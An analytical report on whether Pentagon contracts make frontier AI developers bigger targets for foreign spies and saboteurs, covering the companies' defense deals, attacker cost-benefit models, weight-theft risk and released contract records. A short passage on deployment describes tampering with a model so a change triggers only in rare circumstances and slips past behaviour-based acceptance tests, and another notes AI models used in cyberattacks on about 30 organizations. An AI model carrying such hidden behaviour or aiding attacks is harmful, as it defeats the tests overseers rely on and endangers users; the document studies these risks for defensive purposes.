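# How Defense Contracts Change Who Targets an AI Developer, and Whether Government Protection Makes Up for It

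## The defense agreements and the question they raise

Since 2024 the leading American AI developers have opened their models to the US military and intelligence agencies. Before that, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all banned, limited or avoided military work. By the autumn of 2026 military staff were using OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok inside classified Pentagon software, and Google had an agreement covering classified networks. Anthropic's model had reached those networks before its rivals' models did, but by then the company had lost its place there in a dispute over terms of use.

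Most of the public argument about these deals concerns what the armed forces may do with the models. The deals may also put the companies at greater risk, because a firm that helps an army gives that army's enemies a reason to target it. But a firm that has trained one of the world's strongest AI models may already be such a prominent target that a contract adds little risk. Does a defense contract change who attacks an AI developer? If it does add danger, does the protection that comes with government backing make up for it?

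### Two kinds of target

The strongest reason to doubt that defense contracts matter much is the value of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more for the most capable models, but they are stored as files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without training it. Every frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the current highest level of capability) has such files, whether or not it has ever sold anything to the military.

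An organization's target profile is more informative than whether someone would like to steal its model's weights. The profile covers which adversaries want something from the organization, what they want, how badly they want it, and how they would try to get it. A contract could change one part of the profile and leave the rest alone. The list of hostile states might stay the same while one of them starts looking for something new, such as the name of the engineer who installs the model at a military site. Or the contract might attract a state that lacks the computers to make much use of stolen weights but badly wants to know what its enemy's staff officers ask the model.

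The word "target" has two different meanings, and people who warn that defense work "makes you a target" often don't say which they mean.

An intelligence target is an organization that a foreign intelligence service tries to spy on, recruit from or secretly tamper with. No legal test determines which organizations are targets. A service chooses them by what it hopes to gain, in peacetime as much as in war.

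A military objective is an object that the law of armed conflict allows a party to a war to attack. Under the usual test, from Article 52 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because the test applies to things such as buildings and machines, OpenAI as a company is not a military objective, but a data center that runs its model for an air force might be one.

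A company can easily be an attractive target without being a legitimate military one. A developer with excellent weights and no military customers is a natural target for spies, but those facts would give a hostile air force no lawful ground for bombing its offices. The reverse is less obvious but possible. A rented server hall might run necessary logistics software for an army, and so be open to lawful attack, while holding nothing worth stealing. Legal status also doesn't predict what a state will do. A government at war may strike things it has no right to strike, and may leave lawful objectives alone because they aren't worth the munitions. Showing that a developer has become a more attractive target therefore takes different evidence from showing that it has become a more legitimate one.

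### What it means to be on a classified network

Much depends on which government networks a model runs on. A classified deployment runs the model on government networks approved for secret information, separate from the company's public service. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since a presidential order of 2025) grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level." *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) described Level 5 as the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 networks handle secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

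A network's security level affects what a spy could find on it. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, is a Level 5 system that people use for jobs like filling out travel forms. The War Department counted more than 1.3 million users in its first five months. In bulk, their unclassified questions could tell a foreign intelligence service a good deal, but not what it could learn from the classified material on a Level 6 or 7 network.

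Work at those higher levels also makes the company a cleared contractor, meaning that the government has approved its facilities and some of its staff to handle classified information. The company then has new duties, including reporting suspicious contacts, and some of its employees know things their colleagues may not. It also gains mission-specific assets, which are things it holds or knows only because of its defense work, such as military test data, briefings, and details of how the model connects to military systems. These assets are the clearest candidates for something a contract adds.

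### The agreements, company by company

**OpenAI** banned all "military and warfare" uses in its usage policy until January 2024, when it removed the ban but kept narrower prohibitions, including one on developing weapons. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once said there were things he would never do with the Pentagon (Hays 2024, *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*). In December 2024 the company announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous military systems, to improve defenses against hostile drones. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon award worth up to $200 million and launched a unit called OpenAI for Government.

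OpenAI held off on classified work at first because it did not think its safeguards and systems were ready, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It reached a classified agreement on February 27, 2026. The deal was for cloud deployment only, with security-cleared OpenAI engineers working alongside the government. An update of March 2 ruled out use by Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) unless the two sides sign a new agreement. ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026. By September it was also in use on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for battlefield awareness and target recognition, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

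**Anthropic** entered defense work first, in November 2024, when it joined Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) to offer its Claude models to US intelligence and defense agencies inside a Palantir environment approved for secret data. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a set of models for customers who work with classified material, and the next month it received a Pentagon award with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Claude was the first model in use on classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that Claude was still the only model available there in February 2026.

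On February 27, the day OpenAI reached its agreement, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from specified defense or federal work. Anthropic had refused to drop limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to hand its services over to another provider. Anthropic received a formal letter on March 4, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

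Removing Claude took longer than six months. On September 10 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that "about 90%" of the classified work had been moved. A month later Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that the replacement was complete (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men have an interest in making the switch sound easy, but Sankar should know whether it is finished because Palantir runs Maven.

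**Google** has the longest history with defense work. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a new Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. That promise was still in its published principles in November 2024, when Hays pointed out that it left plenty of room for other military work. Google dropped it in 2025, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. That July it received its own award, worth up to $200 million, and in December 2025 its Gemini models were the first to go live on GenAI.mil. News of a classified agreement came out at the end of April 2026, shortly before the Pentagon confirmed it, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

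**Meta** is the exception among these companies. It barred military use of its Llama models until November 2024, when it opened them to US defense agencies and their contractors. In May 2025 it announced that it would work with Anduril on headsets for soldiers, which is a hardware business and only partly an AI one. It was not among the companies that received the July 2025 awards, and the Pentagon did not name it in the 2026 classified-network announcement. But it does have a personal tie to the military, because the Army has sworn its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, into a new corps of technology executives, together with Sankar and two men who had held senior posts at OpenAI. Contract ceilings don't measure that kind of connection, but a foreign intelligence service choosing people to watch would probably notice it.

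xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, received the fourth of the 2025 awards and is now part of SpaceX. On May 1, 2026 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle.

The Pentagon called all eight leading frontier AI companies, but NVIDIA is best known for chips, and Oracle and AWS mainly supply computing. The agreements were also some way from working deployments. When the Pentagon announced them, some of the companies were still settling the details, and it gave no date for the models' arrival. Two months later, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the limits written into the contracts.

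As of December 2026, OpenAI and xAI have models in classified use. Google has a classified agreement and a large unclassified presence, but it is unclear from public reporting how much Gemini is used for classified work. Meta still has only a marginal role.

Anthropic is barred from Pentagon work, with two qualifications. First, the courts haven't finished. In late August a federal district judge called the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, and its related actions, "illegal and baseless." But the Pentagon had designated the company under two different laws, and on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation before it, as reported in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on November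 20 that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case. Second, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, may never have stopped using Anthropic's models. In May it was reportedly using Mythos, which is said to have significant abilities in cyber warfare, despite the ban.

### What "up to $200 million" means

In 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to four companies, "each with a $200M ceiling," according to the announcement reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. News stories often call these "$200 million contracts," but the companies could receive less. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* notes that the total would reach $800 million only if the office used every option on all four contracts, which was not guaranteed. The Pentagon did not say how much it would pay under the 2026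 classified agreements, or whether it would pay at all.

Even the full $200 million ceiling is small compared with the companies' other income. OpenAI reported annualized revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, so the ceiling would have been 2% of that if the Pentagon had paid all of it within a year. The Bulletin counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked in one fiscal year for the Pentagon work of nine AI firms, but that total is a poor measure of what the military spends on frontier models. The Bulletin chose firms that had won awards from the AI office or owned a sizable stake in a winner, which brought in very large companies with other defense business. AWS, for instance, had government contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, according to Hays.

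The early deals were small and seem not to have changed these companies' standing with foreign spies very much. Military use in late 2024 consisted mostly of small projects and tests, and a spy service that wanted into OpenAI at that point surely wanted the technology. But a contract's price is generally a poor guide to how much it makes a company a target. A cheap contract to connect a model to a targeting system may give a company's engineers more knowledge that an enemy would pay for than an expensive contract for office software. Price matters even less to whether an attack would be lawful, since the legal test depends on what an object contributes to military action. What the companies hold and do under these contracts is better evidence, and some of it is now public because *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records that The Intercept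 sued to obtain.

### The comparison that would answer the question

Even if AI companies with Pentagon contracts suffered far more foreign intrusions than those without, that would not show that the contracts were to blame. The Pentagon sought out the companies with the strongest models, and foreign spies want those models too, so they would target many of the same companies regardless of the contracts.

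Comparing a company with its own past has a similar problem. OpenAI in December 2026 has a great deal of military work that it did not have in December 2023. It also has much more powerful models, many more employees and a far larger public profile, and any of these could account for a rise in attacks. The reporting duties of cleared contractors further complicate the comparison. A company that must report suspicious approaches to the government will record more of them than one that can ignore them, even if both receive the same number.

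Anthropic looks like a natural experiment, though a weak one so far, because it had classified work for over a year and then lost it while continuing to train frontier models. Only about two months have passed since the Pentagon stopped using Claude, intrusions often take longer than that to discover, and the NSA may still be a customer. Employees also still know what they learned under the contract. An engineer who spent a year fitting Claude into military systems is about as useful to a foreign recruiter in December as in August, and perhaps easier to approach if the employer has stopped watching for that risk.

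Meta offers a different kind of comparison, because anyone who accepts the license can download Llama's weights, which leaves little reason to steal them. If foreign intelligence services targeted Meta employees who work on military projects, stealing Llama would be an unlikely motive. But they might be after the personal data Meta holds on billions of people, which spies have long wanted.

No single case will isolate the effect of a defense contract, so the evidence has to come from several sources. It must support a comparison between a company with defense contracts and the same company without them, with the same models on the same date. Without the contracts, the company would still have its model weights, research secrets and famous name. It would lack the cleared staff, the military data and the servers running military work, along with any protection the government gives only to suppliers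 it depends on.

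## How a defense contract could change an attacker's decision

Economists who study computer security often model attackers as weighing the likely gain from an attack against its cost. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple form of this rule, in which attacking a defended target is worthwhile only if the benefit of success, multiplied by the chance of success, is greater than the cost of trying.

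A state also has to think about what the victim's side might do in return. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), a paper on alliances, handles this by multiplying the harm from retaliation by the chance that the allies retaliate. Adding a term of that kind gives the condition for an attack:

p × V > C + B

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is the prize's value to the attacker, C is the cost of the attack, and B is the expected retaliation. In the alliance paper, an attacker who suffers retaliation also loses the benefit of attacking, which fits an invasion that allies might push back. A spy who has copied a file keeps the copy whatever sanctions follow, so here retaliation adds a cost but doesn't remove the benefit.

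Under this condition, a very valuable prize is hard to defend. If the prize is worth twice as much as C and B together, defenses must stop at least half of all attempts to remove the incentive to attack. If it is worth a hundred times as much, they must stop at least 99%.

### What a contract does to each term

A defense contract adds mission-specific assets and the option of sabotage to V, since an attacker can now gain by disabling or tampering with a model that an army uses. The contract doesn't make the model weights themselves more valuable.

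These additions are worth more to some attackers than to others. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen training technique is worth much only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it. Even stolen weights are useful only to an attacker with computers to run them. Most military information can be used without that computing power, so a contract may raise V most for the states that would gain least from the weights.

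A contract can lower p by requiring the developer to protect its model. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), for example, proposes that Washington make federal contracts conditional on controls that stop any single employee from removing critical weights. But a contract can also raise p by giving attackers new ways in. The research organization RAND (2024) listed 38 methods an attacker might use to steal weights, including going through vendors with access to information and finding extra, less secure copies. Installing a model at a military site can add both vendors with access and another copy to steal.

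Protection also raises C, though perhaps not by much for the attackers who matter most. A major intelligence service has already paid for its hackers and tools, and RAND notes that one more operation costs it far less than building those capabilities did. The service mainly gives up the chance to use the same people elsewhere, and it risks exposing a secret software flaw that it hoped to use again. Security that would make an attack too expensive for a criminal gang may barely affect such a service's decision.

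A contract could lower B by making the victim look like a fair target. In October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may be a legitimate target for a retaliatory strike," referring to Western satellites that were helping Ukraine, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia warns West we can target your commercial satellites* (2022). CSIS's *Russia Threatens to Target Commercial Satellites* called Moscow's interest unsurprising because commercial satellites were contributing so much on the battlefield. A government that can present its victim as part of the enemy's war effort may expect a milder reaction from other countries. But it could be wrong, because Washington might respond more forcefully to an attack on a supplier that its forces depend on.

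For spying, B is probably already low. *America's Endangered AI* argues that weak American responses to earlier cybertheft encouraged more of it, and Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. If a spy service expects almost no punishment for stealing from a civilian company, it gains little from being able to call the company a military one. Open sabotage and missile strikes carry a serious risk of retaliation, so making the victim look more like a military target could matter much more there.

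The terms also affect one another. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who chooses how much effort to spend, and a bigger prize justifies more effort. A contract that raises V may therefore raise p as well, because a state that would have attacked anyway now tries harder. If a developer improves its security while also acquiring more valuable material, p may fall by less than its security staff expected.

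### The case that a contract adds little

The main objection to this argument is that frontier developers are already top targets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, as attractive to everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a major adversary that stole weights could erase years of technological advantage. Arnold (2025) compares the labs to private nuclear facilities in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* and writes that rival intelligence services already target them as strategic sites. David Feith testified to Congress that China's intelligence apparatus has "every reason" to follow American innovation into private companies, including frontier AI labs.

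None of these warnings depends on a military contract. The copying that Chinese AI companies have done through distillation (training one model on another's outputs) doesn't depend on one either. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) traces that copying back to at least late 2024.

In terms of the formula, the objection is that the weights already make p × V so much larger than C + B that a capable state will attack with or without a contract. Adding some military test data would not change that decision. If the state has also assigned its best people already, it has no extra effort to add. On this view, the contract does not increase the developer's exposure, and any protection that comes with it is a pure gain.

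This argument is strong on whether China, for one, would like to steal weights from OpenAI or Google, but weaker on how hard China tries. RAND distinguishes between standard operations, which leading cyber powers can run more than 100 times a year, and the "handful" that the most capable states make a top priority. An intelligence service with only a handful of top-priority operations has to choose between an AI lab and, say, a missile program or a foreign ministry. A defense contract could move the lab up its list of priorities.

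The limit RAND described in 2024 may be loosening. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese operators had used its models against about 30 organizations with little human involvement. If AI makes serious operations take much less effort, a state can be less selective about its targets, and the objection gets stronger.

It is unclear from the public record how hard states are trying to steal model weights. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. That would be a little surprising if the world's best hackers had been trying their hardest, because RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach the level of security needed to stop them. But many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of never became public. Some thefts may therefore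 have happened without anyone announcing them or even noticing.

### Sabotage as a separate motive

The objection is weakest for a state that doesn't want the weights. Such a state may want only to blind or disrupt an enemy's army, and it cares about the developer because the developer supplies that army.

Russia attacked the American satellite company Viasat in February 2022. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, the attack knocked thousands of modems off Viasat's KA-SAT network, which served military and commercial customers, according to PortSwigger's *Attack took place one hour before Russia invaded Ukraine*. In *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine*, US Secretary of State Blinken (2022) said that Russia had attacked commercial satellite networks to disrupt Ukrainian command and control. The Danish Ministry of Defence's *Russia behind destructive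 cyberattack against satellite equipment* also says the attack was aimed at the Ukrainian armed forces' communications.

Viasat's network was worth attacking because Ukrainian forces used it, and a satellite company without such a customer would have been at much less risk that morning. Neither government suggested that Russia was after Viasat's technology. The attack also disabled tens of thousands of other customers' terminals outside Ukraine, including some that supported wind turbines.

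An attacker could take an AI developer's military deployment offline, or tamper with the model so that it gives subtly bad answers. The attack might not need to do much damage. *America's Endangered AI* lists the loss of users' trust as one of attackers' main aims, and says they especially want national leaders to doubt that AI systems will work in a crisis. Even a mistaken suspicion of tampering could lead a commander to stop using the model.

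Fear of a powerful model can also motivate sabotage, even without a defense contract. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance through covert cyberattacks or possibly strikes on data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar pattern of escalation and cites precedents such as the US-Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program. A state acting on this fear would attack the computers used for training to stop the next model, while a state at war would attack the servers running the model its enemy already uses. The contract matters much more in wartime, though it could add to the fear if it convinces a rival that each new model will go straight to the American military.

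How much a wartime saboteur gains depends on how easily the army can do without the model. If staff officers can switch from ChatGPT to Gemini in an afternoon, disabling ChatGPT achieves little. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude on its classified networks, which suggests switching was not trivial, although the Pentagon might have moved faster in an emergency. Having several suppliers reduces what an attacker gains by disabling any one of them.

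### How much protection would make up for the added exposure

Let q be the chance that someone makes a serious attempt in a given year, p the chance that the attempt succeeds, and L the developer's loss if it does. The developer's expected loss for the year is then q × p × L.

Write 0 for the company without the contract and 1 for the same company with it. Protection fully offsets the added exposure when the expected loss with the contract is no higher than the loss without it:

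q₁ × p₁ × L₁ ≤ q₀ × p₀ × L₀

Dividing both sides by q₁ × L₁ × p₀ gives the break-even condition:

p₁/p₀ ≤ (q₀ × L₀) / (q₁ × L₁)

The left side is the share of an attack's original chance of success that remains after protection. The right side shrinks as the contract attracts more attacks or makes a successful attack more damaging.

Two invented cases show how much a company's initial risk of attack matters. The first company is a moderately attractive target before it takes on defense work. The second is the kind the objection describes, which someone will almost certainly attack even without defense work. Losses are in arbitrary units.

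| | Moderate target (invented) | Top target (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious attempt (q), without and with the contract | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.95 → 0.97 |
| Loss if it succeeds (L), without and with the contract | 100 → 120 | 100 → 105 |
| Largest p₁/p₀ that breaks even | 50/72 = 0.694 | 95/101.85 = 0.933 |
| Required fall in p | about 31% | about 7% |

The moderate target needs protection that cuts an attacker's chance of success by nearly a third. The top target needs a cut of only about 7%, partly because its q was already close to 1 and could not rise much. So if the objection is right, government protection could fairly easily make up for the added risk of a defense contract for the strongest developers, provided the protection is real. This would be harder for a company like Meta when it releases weights openly, because military work would then make up a larger share of what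 spies might want.

Only protection that depends on the contract should count toward the fall in p. A presidential memorandum on AI, NSPM-11, calls for more high-security computing facilities for advanced AI development, according to OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge*. If any frontier developer can use them, they lower p₀ as well as p₁, and a company can't credit its defense work for the improvement. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the intelligence agencies needed to devote more resources to protecting AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). They described this as a need of American AI companies in general.

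### A second copy of the weights

A classified deployment normally needs its own copy of the weights, which conflicts with RAND's general advice to keep all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems. But a copy on a classified network may be better guarded than the original. RAND's highest security level includes storing the weights on a completely isolated network and protecting them to the same standard as top-secret intelligence.

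Suppose, again with invented numbers, that thieves have a 20% chance of stealing the weights from the company's main store and a 5% chance of stealing the new copy, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that both copies stay safe is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. Adding the new copy therefore raises the chance of a theft from 20% to 24%, even though the new copy is only a quarter as likely to be stolen as the old one.

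To bring the total risk back to 20%, the company would have to cut the risk at its main store by about a fifth, to about 15.8%, because (1 − 0.158) × 0.95 is about 0.80. Even a perfectly safe classified network for the new copy would only return the total to the original 20%. A contract therefore makes the weights safer overall only if the government's help, or the discipline that comes with the contract, also improves security on the company's own systems.

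Real risks are unlikely to be independent, since the same software flaw or disloyal engineer might expose both copies. This has little effect on the chance that at least one copy is stolen, which would be 20% if thieves could get the new copy only when they also got the old one, and 25% if the two thefts never happened together. The effect on sabotage is larger. If 20% and 5% were instead the chances of an attacker disabling each copy, the chance of losing both at once would be 1% if the risks were independent but could be as high as 5% if they were linked.

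### What the model leaves out

A defense contract may attract a new attacker as well as encourage an existing one, but the break-even condition treats all attackers as one. If one state has a 10% chance per year of successfully attacking a developer, and a contract attracts a second state with an independent 5% chance, the yearly chance of at least one successful attack rises to 14.5%. Protection would have to cut each state's chance by about 32% to bring the total back to 10%, and protection that works against theft may do little against sabotage. The two states would also do different kinds of damage, which a single L doesn't distinguish.

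L covers only the developer's own loss. If an enemy disabled a model during a battle, L would include the contract the company might lose but not the deaths of soldiers. The condition also leaves out the contract's revenue and the price of the protection. And it relies on averages, which are a poor guide for a company that one very large theft could ruin.

The biggest difficulty is that nobody outside the intelligence services, and perhaps nobody inside them, knows the inputs. RAND asked experts to rate how feasible each method of theft was for different attackers, and the experts disagreed much more about the most capable states than about ordinary criminals. q also matters most here for those states. A developer that wrongly assumed it was already a top target might settle for a 7% improvement when it needed 31%.

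## What contract records show the companies hold and do

Outsiders now know something about what a state would find if it broke into OpenAI, though they can't tell how hard a state is trying. In September 2026 The Intercept reported on the companies' Pentagon contracts, and Anthropic's lawsuit against the government has made other details public.

### The released documents

The Intercept had to sue for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, which Biddle describes as paperwork from the 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, together with later amendments.

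The government heavily redacted many of the pages. It added items to the list of what it was buying as the project went on, but blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's contract is the only one released that covers a classified deployment. In an amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated February 27, 2026, the government redacted the entire section called "System Oversight."

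Even without redactions, the released pages would reveal little about the deployment that the Pentagon relied on most, in which Anthropic's models reached classified systems through contractors such as Palantir. The pages cover only Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office. Under that agreement, the company was still working out possible uses, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit.

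It is not even certain which pages are final. One version of OpenAI's contract includes a request for a special model with "minimal refusal rates," one that would rarely turn down a military request. OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed contract, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard that answer. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft. Because of this uncertainty, any single clause is weak evidence of what the parties agreed to.

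Ordinary procurement data reveals far less. The contract database HigherGov lists OpenAI's prototype agreement at $1,999,999, about 1% of the ceiling the Pentagon announced. It describes OpenAI's one-year deal with US Cyber Command, worth up to $3.5 million, only as "AI platform training." Both are "other transaction agreements," contracts that are exempt from many of the usual procurement rules. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command*, calls public transparency about these agreements "crumbling."

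The contracts can show what there is to steal, though not always whether it was transferred, and they can't show whether any foreign service has tried to steal it.

### What the Pentagon and the companies tell each other

All four prototype agreements have a two-way "information sharing" provision. The companies may receive test datasets for military uses of AI, briefings on the Pentagon's missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI.

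The test datasets could reveal a lot if stolen. According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon wants methods for building tests that cover unclassified, secret and top secret work. The tests should identify the abilities a particular mission needs, break them into measurable tasks, and put those tasks into realistic scenarios. A thief would learn which jobs the military hopes to give to AI, what it counts as a good answer and, if the scores were included, which jobs the model does badly.

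In return, the companies advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and brief it on how well their models perform, what people may soon use them for, and where they expect the technology to go. Google agreed to tell it about the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" in both classified and unclassified settings. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies are also due to run tabletop exercises (games that simulate real-world situations) with the Pentagon. Depending on the scenario, a participant could learn a good deal about how American officers expect a crisis to unfold.

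The companies must also forecast the risks of coming models so that the military can "avoid strategic surprise." Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favored risks the labs find convenient to discuss. If she is right, a stolen forecast might not be worth much.

A company's private expectations for its next model would be more useful to a spy, and the contract gives the Pentagon a version of them. A spy who can't get at Google's research plans might find a summary of them in a Pentagon office, where Google doesn't control security.

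### Engineers at military commands

Under OpenAI's February amendment, the engineers who help the government use the company's system "can be deployed to warfighting support settings," including combatant commands. Combatant commands are the headquarters that plan and run American operations in a region or in a field such as cyber warfare.

An engineer at one of these places could learn things that may not be in any file at OpenAI's offices, such as which units depend on the model, what data it can reach, and what officers do when it fails. A foreign intelligence service would find this engineer one of the most useful people at the company to recruit or bug. The released pages show that OpenAI may send engineers to such places, but not how many have gone or where.

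Anthropic's staff also needed access to secrets. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's employees also held personal clearances, which they still had in March 2026, after the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

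Some of the sensitive knowledge at these companies comes from the people they hire rather than from the contracts. OpenAI recruited Paul Nakasone, a former head of Cyber Command, before it won the Cyber Command deal. A foreign intelligence service would want to know what he knows even if OpenAI had never sold anything to the military.

Poulson also reports that Anthropic had been working with the CIA and an Australian intelligence agency since at least late 2023, about a year before it announced its partnership with Palantir. If so, anyone comparing attacks on Anthropic before and after it began defense work would have to use an earlier start date than the public announcements suggest.

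### Who runs the model, and what its developer can see

Anthropic and OpenAI have described different ways of putting a model on a classified network. Anthropic handed over a finished copy and had no further control of it, while OpenAI still runs part of the system.

Anthropic trained a Claude Gov model and delivered it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and the cloud providers then tested the model by giving it prompts that resembled real work and comparing its answers with those of a baseline model and of people. If it passed, they approved it for use on the contractor's platform.

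After that, Anthropic could not see what users asked, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores either. The deployed model did not change on its own, and Anthropic could alter it only by training a replacement, which went through the same testing.

Much of this account comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public-sector work. In April 2026 the company likewise told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch," according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had an obvious reason to play down its access, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to disable Claude in the middle of a war. But its account is probably right. The government had just as strong a reason to prove that the access existed, yet it offered no evidence against the account and, according to the U.S. District Court for the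 Northern District of California, backed away from the accusation.

Under this arrangement, a spy who broke into Anthropic might steal the weights of Claude Gov but wouldn't find the questions officers had asked it, because Anthropic never had them.

A saboteur would have to tamper with a model before delivery and get the change past the Pentagon's tests. Those tests examine how a model behaves, so they might miss a change that takes effect only in rare circumstances. The judge observed that many companies supplying defense software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. An intruder who controlled such a company's systems might be able to do the same.

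OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack," the protective software that goes with its model. This includes classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses, which OpenAI can update after the model is in service. The company says the classifiers let it check for itself that the Pentagon is respecting the contract's limits. The deal is cloud-only, which rules out copies of the model on devices in the field, where an enemy might capture them.

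OpenAI may therefore be better able to stop misuse than Anthropic was. But checking how people use a model requires examining some of that use, so OpenAI's software, and perhaps some of its cleared employees, must handle a kind of material that Anthropic never saw.

All of that material may stay inside the classified network, where someone who hacked OpenAI's ordinary office systems couldn't reach it. On the unclassified GenAI.mil platform, data stays in the government's environment and isn't used to train public models, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. But OpenAI needs some way to send updates into the classified system, and a saboteur would want to find it. An attacker who had compromised OpenAI could exploit the control that helps the company enforce its rules.

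It is unclear how Google and xAI host their classified models. The released pages about the two companies have no oversight section like the one in OpenAI's amendment, but those pages don't include their classified agreements. As Vincent notes, suppliers and deployment methods vary across Pentagon systems, so a company may have more access in some than in others.

### What the military has used the models for

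Claude's best-documented military use was in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's battlefield software. Maven combines many of the military's data sources and helps people analyze them. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) lists satellite and drone imagery, phone locations, social media, radar and infrared sensors among the wider Maven program's sources. The Army has used the system to help find and choose potential targets. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier, which confirms that Claude had been part of it.

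That doesn't mean Claude was choosing targets. Maven's image recognition is older than Claude, and the uses that Anthropic describes for its work with defense contractors include reviewing documents and spotting trends in complex data. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that language models have many such "boring applications." Even these could interest a spy, because a list of the documents that a headquarters asked Claude to summarize might show what the headquarters was planning.

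Reports about particular operations are less certain. On January 3, 2026, American special forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that the forces used Claude through Palantir in the raid, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. An Anthropic executive then asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude, which alarmed the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that the question was meant as disapproval. In what appears to be the same episode, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

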